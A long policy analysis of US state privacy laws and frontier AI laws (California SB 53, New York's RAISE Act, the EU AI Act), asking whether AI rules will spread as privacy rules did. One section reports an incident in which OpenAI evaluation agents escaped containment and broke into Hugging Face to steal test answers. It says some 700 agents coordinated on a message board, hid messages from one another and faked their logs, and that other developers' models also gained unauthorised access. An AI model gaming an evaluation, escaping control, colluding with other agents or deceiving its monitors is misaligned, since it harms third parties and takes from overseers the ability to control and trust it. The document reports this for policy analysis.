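The point about resemblance is now largely out of date, because Chander and colleagues were comparing proposals, and most of the states that went on to enact laws chose the Washington text, which draws a good deal on European law. Tech Policy Press' *A Post-Mortem on State Privacy Legislation* traces the Washington bill to a Microsoft-led campaign to bring in concepts from the GDPR. Early versions of the bill copied the GDPR's idea that a company's "legitimate interest" can justify processing data. Virginia-style laws also use the GDPR's distinction between controllers, which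 decide how to use data, and processors, which handle it on their behalf.

Chander and colleagues may still be right about what prompted legislators to act. California showed that a state could pass a general privacy law and that voters would support a stronger one. Trying to block every state bill then became risky for companies, so it made sense to offer legislators a milder text. The lobbying for the Virginia model makes more sense as a response to California than to Europe, because no American state was about to enact the GDPR. If so, California's influence mostly produced laws that its own privacy advocates would consider too weak. In Vogel's account, companies lobby to spread the strict standard they already meet, but here many lobbied for a weaker one.

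### Data transfers and the US president

The GDPR also reaches American companies through the transfer agreements, under which they voluntarily commit to follow European standards for data from Europe. The EU and the United States rely on these agreements because the European Commission has never found that the United States as a whole protects personal data adequately. The FTC can act against companies that break that commitment.

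The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two of these schemes. Safe Harbor lasted from 2000 until October 2015, when the court ruled in a case that began with a complaint about Facebook by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. Privacy Shield replaced it nine months later, and the court struck it down in July 2020 in another case involving Schrems. The current scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, began in July 2023.

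Both rulings were based on surveillance by the US government, which companies could not fix by improving their own practices. President Biden tried to meet the court's objections with an executive order in October 2022. It required intelligence agencies to collect only what is necessary and proportionate, and it set up a review court within the executive branch to hear Europeans' complaints. A later president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress. In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how the agencies apply the order, leaving it without a quorum. The EU's General Court still upheld the framework that September, and Philippe Latombe, the French politician who had challenged it, appealed.

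Each scheme has been fragile, but both governments have rebuilt the arrangement every time because so much trade relies on it. In the three years between Privacy Shield and its successor, many companies instead used standard contracts approved by the Commission. These were not always safe either, since Meta's €1.2 billion fine was for transfers under such contracts. The SECURE Data Act would give the Secretary of Commerce explicit authority to make agreements like Privacy Shield, according to Kerry. The limits on surveillance would still rest on the president's order.

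### Why the laws lasted

A state privacy law can last at least a few years without special legal protection against repeal. California's law has such protection, which makes repeal in Sacramento difficult and is the most obvious explanation for the law's survival. But the other 18 state laws in force are ordinary statutes that a legislature can repeal by majority vote, and no state has repealed one, though none took effect before 2023. The CCPA itself survived its first two years without special protection, although Mactaggart could always threaten another initiative.

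Privacy rules may also have lasted because companies adapted to them. Once a firm has built a system for opt-outs and deletion requests, it gains less from repeal. This may be why business groups seldom ask for a return to no general privacy law, though they still want to be rid of the state versions. In *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, Crenshaw (2026) told the House subcommittee that the US Chamber of Commerce had called for a single national framework for over a decade and that the bill would achieve it. CCIA also wants one. Companies that have already adapted to a Virginia-style law could comply with the SECURE Data Act fairly cheaply and would gain a uniform rule, so they have a reason to support preemption.

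Deadlock in Congress best explains why federal law has not overridden the CCPA, and that deadlock has depended partly on luck. In 2022, a bill with nearly unanimous committee support stalled because the Speaker came from San Francisco. Two years later, Republicans blocked the next bill for reasons that had little to do with protecting California. CAN-SPAM shows that Congress can quickly override a strict state privacy law when both parties agree on a weaker replacement.

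State legislatures probably left their own privacy laws alone in large part because the requirements were mild. Deadlock in Congress doesn't explain that choice. The audits found weak compliance even in California, where penalties have also been small. Most companies would struggle to justify an expensive campaign against rules that cost them so little.

If that is right, the most expensive provisions should attract the most resistance. The disputes over private lawsuits in Washington State and Vermont fit this, and Illinois is a sharper test. Its biometric privacy law, passed in 2008, lets people sue for set damages without showing further harm, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a company could be liable for every scan of the same person's fingerprint. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to a single recovery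 for repeated scans, which removed the law's most expensive feature but kept the rest, including the right to sue. A costly law can therefore last, though perhaps only in a weakened form. The GDPR has also lasted while imposing much larger fines, although the European Commission has proposed amending it.

Mild state laws and federal deadlock may reinforce each other. If state privacy laws cost companies little, business groups can hold out for a federal bill with no right to sue. A law in a large state that exposed companies to lawsuits over everyday tracking would make waiting more expensive. Business groups might then accept a bill closer to the ADPPA, with limited lawsuits in return for preemption. Passing a much stricter state law could therefore finally persuade Congress to override it.

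## What the frontier AI laws require and how developers have responded

California's and New York's frontier AI laws are both milder than the bills they grew out of. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the bill would have required yearly outside audits of the leading developers and a way to shut their models down. Wiener's follow-up, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has neither requirement. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the country. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the incidents that companies must report, according to a California Assembly analysis.

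New York legislators passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to follow California's frontier AI law. She signed the rewritten law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

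Mild requirements probably helped state privacy laws last, and they may do the same for the frontier AI laws. They also mean that developers have to change less.

### Nearly the same law in two states

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

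Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk. It must cover, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if so, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why.

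"Catastrophic risk" covers only a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that this definition leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage.

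SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model must be. The California Assembly analysis says developers only have to disclose whether and how they assess and manage the risks. But a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. A careful lawyer would therefore keep the framework vague, since a company that makes fewer commitments is less likely to violate one, as with the privacy policies that the FTC enforces.

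The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, copies California's definitions almost word for word, including the computing and revenue thresholds. It departs from SB 53 in several ways that could matter in practice:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.
- The framework must describe the company's approach "in detail", which gives the state a better argument against a vague one.
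- Large developers must file a statement that identifies their main owners, and they share the cost of the office that administers the law.
- That office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can write rules, including additional reporting requirements.

California protects employees who report catastrophic risks or violations, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent section. SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule on the subject adopted since the start of 2025, so local governments cannot add stricter requirements. In both states, the main penalty clause applies only to large developers. A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million has some duties but faces no civil penalty under that clause for ignoring them.

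The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### What the EU adds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

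The provider of such a model must evaluate it, which includes trying to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The EU requires companies to manage the risks, while the states mostly require them to describe how they do so and then act as described. The EU also requires all providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with European copyright law.

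| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers that put such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based |
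| What they publish | Safety framework; transparency report for each model | Safety framework; transparency report for each model | Summary of training data |
| What they give officials | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus an ownership statement every two years | Technical documentation on request |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | "Without undue delay" |
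| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office for ownership statements | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for duties; 2 August 2026 for fines |

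The EU and California laws differ most in their penalties. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could in principle owe the EU €600 million for a violation that would cost it $1 million in California. Even for a company just large enough to come under SB 53's heavier duties, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. SB 53 penalties could add up if a company broke several duties, but the law does not count each affected person as a separate violation, which the CCPA can do.

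### Who signed the EU's code

The AI Act's duties are general, so the European Commission had 13 independent experts draw up a voluntary Code of Practice that spells them out. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes three chapters: transparency and copyright, which are for all providers of general-purpose models, and safety and security, which is only for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

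Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. About 26 companies had signed at the start of August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's published list has 21 companies that signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No Chinese developer is on the list.

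Google signed the code but warned that it and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. It also objected to provisions that might expose trade secrets or depart from existing copyright law. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that the rest was bad for innovation and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

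Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by the Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says a company that doesn't sign the code has to show compliance in some other way. Such a company also gives up the legal certainty that signatories receive, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

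xAI's choice is surprising if one assumes that safety rules are what developers most dislike. The safety chapter is the longest and most demanding of the three, yet xAI accepted it and rejected the rules on copyright and transparency. A plausible reason is that the safety chapter largely asks for things that leading developers had already promised to do, while copyright rules could restrict the data they train on. If so, the signatures are better evidence of what companies found affordable than of what the code changed.

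### The developers' own documents

Several companies had safety frameworks long before any of these laws applied. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. California's legislators acknowledged these voluntary efforts in the text of SB 53, but said a mandatory rule was needed because some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

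A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the company published it because of SB 53. Nobody seems to have studied these frameworks as Frankenreiter studied privacy policies, and such a study would have little statistical power because there are so few frontier developers.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy, which it said might go beyond what the law requires. When Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy in February 2026, it openly dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. A company can drop a commitment more easily when it is in a document that the company does not regard as legally binding.

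The separation may not hold up in court. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so California's Attorney General could argue that a voluntary policy counts as one.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the passage was ambiguously worded and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. When a company writes the rules it has to follow, whether it has complied can depend on how it worded them.

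It is harder to find out what the same companies give the EU. Signatories of the safety chapter must send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where publishing them helps manage the risks. Outsiders therefore can't compare Anthropic's Californian and European documents.

The requirements suggest that the European code and California's law overlap heavily. The code lists four risks that signatories must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation of people. The first three are close to California's definition of catastrophic risk. That definition does not include manipulation, and Anthropic did not mention it when announcing its Californian framework. A company could write one framework that covers the longer European list and use it everywhere, or add a European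 supplement to its Californian framework. Either would be cheap compared with training a model, so the choice probably depends more on lawyers' preferences than on safety.

Published frameworks are also harder to check than a website's trackers, because outsiders normally can't see whether a company ran the tests its framework describes. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, points out that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more favourable. It argues that SB 53 at least produces evidence on which later laws can build, but it also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate what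 companies tell it.

Some signs suggest that frameworks affect developers' conduct. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on a coming model, Astra, in August 2026 because the model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. SB 53 makes it risky for a company to ignore such a threshold after publishing it. But OpenAI had set such thresholds since 2023, and the pause came weeks after an embarrassing security failure, so it is weak evidence of the law's effect.

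However, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades nine leading AI companies, has warned that many of them are quietly walking back their safety commitments, according to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. SB 53 lets a large developer weaken its framework, but the company must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

### Products that reached Europe late

AI companies have often launched products in the United States months before Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 and to people in the EU that July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns. Meta launched its AI assistant in the EU about a year and a half after launching it in the United States. Apple did not release Apple Intelligence on European iPhones until the spring of 2025, and blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

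Meta went further and used its licence to exclude people and companies in the EU from some models. In July 2024 it announced that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because it considered European regulation too unpredictable. The licences for Llama 3.2 that September and Llama 4 in 2025 gave no rights in the multimodal models to people who live in the EU or companies based there. They could still use products that others had built with these models.

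These cases show that developers can treat Europe differently, but most involved laws other than the AI Act. Meta's main concern in 2024 was whether the GDPR allowed it to train on Europeans' posts. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, after all of these decisions.

The cases also concern where a company sells a product, while the frontier laws deal mostly with how it tests and secures a model. Delaying a launch in Paris does not by itself change how safe the model is in Chicago. But a company could release a model in the United States before finishing the tests and paperwork for the EU. Europeans would then get a model that had been through more checks, although the model itself might be identical. Launch dates alone aren't enough to tell whether this has happened, because a company may delay a European launch for many reasons.

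No developer appears to have withheld a frontier model from California to avoid SB 53. Blocking Californian users would not change whether a company counts as a frontier developer, because the law's definition depends on computing power, not on where customers live. Most of the leading American developers are also based in the state. A company could stay below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it would have to give up training at the frontier or rely on more efficient methods. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different Californian AI law, which requires developers to disclose what data they trained on.

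New York's rule is harder to avoid by relocating, because it applies even when a model operates only partly in the state. It covers a Texas developer whose chatbot is available to people in Buffalo.

### An attack that California's law did not cover

The first serious test of SB 53 came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking skills when AI agents exploited a software flaw and reached the internet, which OpenAI had meant to keep them off. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the evaluation. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that they seem to have done all this without express instructions from a human. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to coordinate, and about 700 joined the attack. According to KQED, Hugging Face discovered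 and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the evaluation.

OpenAI disclosed the attack itself. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. The reason is in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
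- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three. The part about deception is harder to rule out. In late August, after Snow spoke, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking, so one could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The state would still have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic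 risk.

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. SB 53 did not require the companies to report those incidents either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

The attack also showed how much the public depends on what companies are willing to reveal. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required outside audits. Its author, Wiener, who was then running for Congress and had an interest in defending the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the attack.

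SB 53 may apply to OpenAI's conduct even if the attack was not reportable. A large developer can be penalised for failing to follow its own framework or for misleading the public about it, even if no one was hurt. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the attack. By early December 2026, there was no public record of a penalty under SB 53.

Official data on incidents is missing too. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), where developers and the public can submit reports, shows no figures, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES must produce an annual summary with anonymised totals starting in January 2027, and New York's equivalent begins a year later. Outsiders currently can't tell whether a year had no reportable incidents or companies failed to report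 them.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, responded to the attack by asking California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This fits Vogel's account of lobbying, since OpenAI was rewriting its own safety rules at the time and a tougher law would impose similar costs on its competitors. OpenAI may also have concluded that the risk was greater than it had thought. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed. However, an executive order can't add to the duties in SB 53, so a wider definition of a reportable incident would need a new statute.

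New York copied California's definition, so the same attack would probably not have been reportable there either. But New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and Hochul has raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch". The office was still very small in the autumn of 2026. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time appointment in September. By November the office had opened registration for large developers, who have until 1 January 2027 to file, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A developer that fails to register will owe $1,000 a day on top of its share of the office's costs. The Attorney General, Letitia James, also announced a separate unit in November to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate harms,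 according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

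## Forecasts by analogy: whether frontier AI rules spread as privacy rules did

The frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to measure their effect elsewhere, the way Frankenreiter and others did for the GDPR. People who expect them to spread mostly argue from older laws. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel both called for a GDPR for AI. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* likens SB 53 to California's car emission standards and the CCPA, on the grounds that both effectively became national benchmarks. That overstates the CCPA's influence, since many websites fail to register opt-outs even from Californians.

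### A forecast from the draft AI Act

The most detailed forecast of this kind is *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, which Siegmann and Anderljung published in August 2022. It was based on the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring software and medical devices, and required chatbots to identify themselves as AI. It did not mention general-purpose models.

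Siegmann and Anderljung expanded Bradford's five conditions and applied them to each kind of system and each duty, asking whether a company that had already built a European version would find it more profitable to sell that version everywhere. Their answers range from "likely" to "likely not", without numerical probabilities.

Whether European AI rules spread depends a lot on when a company has to "fork" a product, or split it into a European version and another one. If a rule affects the training data, the company has to fork early and do most of the work twice. If a change at the end is enough, two versions cost little more than one. Tesla, for example, limited Autopilot in Europe with a software update and did not change its cars elsewhere.

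On this reasoning, the rules for AI in medical devices were likely to spread. Manufacturers tend to sell one device worldwide, and repeating the safety studies for a second version would be very expensive. Rules for hiring software might spread. Rules for policing, border control and credit scoring probably would not, because governments or local firms run those systems. Siegmann and Anderljung were more confident that documentation and cybersecurity duties would spread than they were about human oversight, which requires more staff for each additional market.

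They thought a Brussels effect was likely for some general-purpose models, depending on whether the final Act covered those models and whether developers would have to change how they train them to comply. Customers could also spread the rules. A firm building hiring software on another company's model might insist in its contract that the model meet European requirements, much as European websites could demand strict terms from American analytics providers.

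They also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, and thought China was more likely to do so than the US Congress. In their view, European-style rules would most plausibly enter US federal law if states passed them first and companies then lobbied for a national version.

### What the GDPR case study can support

Siegmann and Anderljung used the GDPR as one of three case studies, alongside European rules on product liability and product safety, and concluded that it had a strong effect on companies abroad. One figure they gave, from a 2019 Princeton undergraduate thesis, was that 58% of popular websites offered Americans both the right to delete their data and the right to take a copy elsewhere. Both rights are cheap to extend, so the figure is poor evidence that companies also extend the GDPR's expensive protections to Americans. Frankenreiter found that few American sites promised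 Americans most of what the law requires.

The two authors doubted their own analogy because they thought privacy law had unusual advantages that AI rules would lack. The GDPR reaches companies with no European office, and much of the cost of complying is fixed. Data collection also comes at the start of production, so a company that wanted two versions of a product would have to build them separately from an early stage.

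The point about forking has not held up well. Yu and colleagues found that popular websites made about half as many connections to trackers when opened from the EU. Those sites evidently decide how much to track after detecting the visitor's location, which is about as late as a fork can happen. Privacy was therefore probably a harder case for the Brussels effect than Siegmann and Anderljung assumed. If so, the effect's modest record on privacy outside Europe is a weaker reason for pessimism about AI rules that affect training.

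### How the predictions have fared

Siegmann and Anderljung were right that European lawmakers might add duties for general-purpose models. They also anticipated that some companies would launch elsewhere first and pay for European compliance later. AI companies have often done this, though usually because of other European laws.

Most of the forecast remains untested. Nobody appears to have counted how many medical devices or hiring tools sold outside Europe follow the Act. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* judged it too soon for an empirical test. It instead forecast, based on the AI market and the Act's text, that the usual theory may overestimate the Act's global impact.

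The best recent evidence for optimism that AI rules will spread is in a Brussels Times opinion article, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026). It reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that cited the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. But an Ohio company that sells AI products in Germany has to obey the Act there, so citing the law is not evidence of how it treats customers in Ohio.

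The prediction that governments would copy the EU AI Act looks weaker. In CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, Anda Bologa found that Peru had passed laws that echo it, while Canada and Brazil had drafted similar frameworks but not finished them. South Korea's AI law of December 2024 uses European terms about risk and transparency, but it doesn't require the same inspections before launch, and its fines are capped at 30 million won (about €21,000). Bologa argues that governments haven't followed Europe more closely because the Act is complicated and expensive to comply with before a product earns anything, and because many of them see more benefit than danger in AI. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* likewise argues that Europe's influence will be limited.

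Laws aimed at frontier developers resemble one another more closely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, finds four recurring measures. It also finds that the stricter state bills failed, while the modest ones that passed mirror what the industry already did. Legislatures may therefore have converged by writing the leading companies' existing practices into law rather than by copying the EU or California. Siegmann and Anderljung had warned that governments facing the same problem can reach the same rule independently.

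### Engler's more limited forecast

Alex Engler was more sceptical overall in *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, which he wrote about the same draft for Brookings in June 2022. He distinguished AI built into international platforms from AI that companies build for one customer at a time. LinkedIn's recommendation systems learn from a worldwide network of users, so LinkedIn would struggle to change them only for Europeans. A developer that makes résumé-screening models for individual employers already builds many separate models, and could follow the European rules for its European clients alone.

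Engler did expect a clear Brussels effect for AI in physical products, but not one that Europe would control alone. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards organisations, which work closely with international ones, so foreign companies and governments can influence the rules before being affected by them.

The two forecasts disagree about whether chatbot labels will spread. Engler expected most websites to label their chatbots everywhere, because adding a line of text is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung observed that a company can just as easily show the line only to Europeans, so the label would spread only if customers elsewhere valued it. The privacy evidence supports Engler somewhat, since most of the sites where Tran and colleagues found a CCPA-style opt-out link showed it even in Illinois, which did not require it. But a label offers very little protection,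 and Engler expected even universal labelling to have only a minor impact.

### Josephson on training data and computing power

In *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, a student paper written in August 2022, Josephson asked the same question about rules that California might pass. Josephson put the chance of a California effect at about 80% for safety requirements on any model trained on Californians' personal information, and at about 20% for requirements that depend on how much computing power a developer used.

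The argument about data is that developers train language models on text from much of the public web, where a blog post seldom reveals whether its author lives in California. A developer in London could not reliably remove Californians' text, and training a second model for everyone else would be expensive. The argument is weaker for a company that trains on its own users' posts, because it can sort accounts by country. Meta's dispute with European regulators in 2024 concerned data of that kind.

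California has not passed such a rule, so the 80% is still a guess. The precedent behind it was also weakly supported. Josephson stated that privacy laws had already produced Brussels and California effects, but the footnote for the GDPR has a string of random letters in place of a source. In another footnote, Josephson acknowledges being unable to find any formal analysis of whether the CCPA had such an effect.

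The figure for computing power was low for two main reasons. Josephson found no public demand for regulating large models, and a developer could sell an earlier snapshot of its model in California, saved before training crossed the threshold, and sell the finished model elsewhere.

The point about demand was soon out of date, because California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 a year later. SB 53 also makes the snapshot trick much less useful, because it covers developers based on what they have trained, not what they sell in California. A company can't avoid the law by training in another state either. Josephson had warned that a rule tied to the location of the computers would fail, because Google already had data centres just across the border in Nevada and listed none in California.

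This doesn't quite make the 20% wrong. Josephson was asking whether companies would choose to extend a Californian rule to customers elsewhere, and SB 53 leaves them little to decide, because its main duties concern the developer's own plans, tests and reports, not its treatment of Californian customers. Someone in Ohio who reads a developer's framework benefits from the developer's compliance with the law. This isn't spillover, because the developer hasn't voluntarily gone further than the law requires.

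### Which parts of a model's life a company can divide

A website deals with each visitor separately, so it can treat each one differently. A developer makes an AI model once and then does several things with it, some of which are much easier to vary by location than others.

Training is the hardest part of development to divide by jurisdiction. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost about $4.6 million to train. If a rule changed how a model had to be trained, a developer that wanted two versions would have to pay for training twice. However, developers can add safeguards after the main training run, by fine-tuning the model or filtering its answers, and a company could turn off a filter outside the strict jurisdiction fairly cheaply. A law that requires safe answers but lets the developer decide how to produce them may therefore spread less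 than one that governs the training data.

Test results apply to the model wherever the company sells it. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a company that finds a fault while testing for Europe may feel compelled to fix it everywhere, especially if an American court could conclude that it knew about the problem. They add that some companies might instead keep their European products separate so that faults found there would not count against them at home.

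Companies can easily release a model in some jurisdictions and not others. They can restrict access by licence, as Meta did with some Llama models, or by app store or internet address.

When a developer uses a model only internally, it has no customers for that model, so regulators can't pressure it by threatening to shut the model out of a market. The EU AI Act applies to models that a provider puts on the EU market, so it may never cover a model that a San Francisco company keeps for its own researchers. Yet internal use can harm outsiders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and limits on sales would not have stopped them. SB 53 does cover internal use, but as ARI notes, developers report their summaries of those risks privately to the government, so the public can't see them, whether in California or in other states.

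A researcher in Nairobi can read the safety reports published under SB 53 as easily as one in Sacramento. Readers outside California cannot enforce the law, though the FTC might still act against a developer that broke a published promise.

### A safety test and a per-user duty

The cost comparison used earlier for a social network gives different results for different AI rules. A hypothetical developer has 50 million users in a strict jurisdiction and 450 million elsewhere. The strict jurisdiction requires a $20 million safety test for each new model.

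Once the developer has paid for the test, selling the tested model to the other 450 million people adds no testing cost. To give them an untested model, it would have to train another one, perhaps for $500 million. So everyone gets the tested model, and they would even if there were 4.5 billion users elsewhere.

Now suppose the strict jurisdiction also requires human reviewers to check conversations that the software flags as dangerous, at $1 per user per year. Extending the reviews to users elsewhere would cost another $450 million a year, while sorting users by location costs $10 million, so the developer reviews only conversations from the strict jurisdiction. It would extend the reviews only if their annual cost fell below about 2.2 cents per user. The cost per user of this kind of work is hard to reduce at scale. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a report that Facebook had between 15,000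 and 35,000 content moderators, and they expected the number of moderators to grow almost in proportion to the number of users unless companies could automate the work.

In the privacy example, a company with more users elsewhere had more reason to run two systems. The same is true of the reviewers but not of the test, so tests suit an industry of very large companies.

The test might not protect users outside the jurisdiction that requires it. If testing takes four weeks and the new model would earn $25 million a week elsewhere, delaying the launch everywhere would cost the developer $100 million, while a staggered launch might cost $5 million. The developer would therefore release the model elsewhere first, and users there would spend a month with a model that nobody had finished testing.

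The other gap appears when the test finds a fault. If fixing it makes the model less useful and loses the developer 20 cents per user, applying the fix in other markets costs $90 million a year, while keeping the original model in service there might cost $30 million. On cost alone, the developer would sell the repaired model in the strict jurisdiction and the faulty one everywhere else. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity might well stop it, but then the protection would depend on courts and customers elsewhere rather than on the cost of running two versions.

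### A handful of companies, many of them in one state

Privacy laws apply to thousands of firms, most of which no regulator will investigate. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says SB 53 covers only a handful, and argues that the law in effect sets a national standard because most major AI companies operate in California. An official could read every framework published under SB 53 in a few weeks, which would be impossible for the privacy policies of every company under the CCPA.

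Siegmann and Anderljung argue that concentration also helps rules spread because, when a few multinationals dominate an industry, they can all adopt a strict rule without any of them gaining an advantage over the others. Their example is the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech, which Google and Facebook applied worldwide.

A few companies that don't follow the rules matter far more in frontier AI than in privacy. If 80% of websites stop selling data, their visitors are better off whatever the other 20% do, but one careless frontier developer can cause a catastrophe even if the other four are careful. Partial spread, which is mostly what privacy law achieved, would therefore protect less against the worst risks of AI. The gaps are likely to include China. Siegmann and Anderljung thought European rules were unlikely to affect Chinese companies' products much, because most of the leading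 firms sold little abroad and the others already made separate versions.

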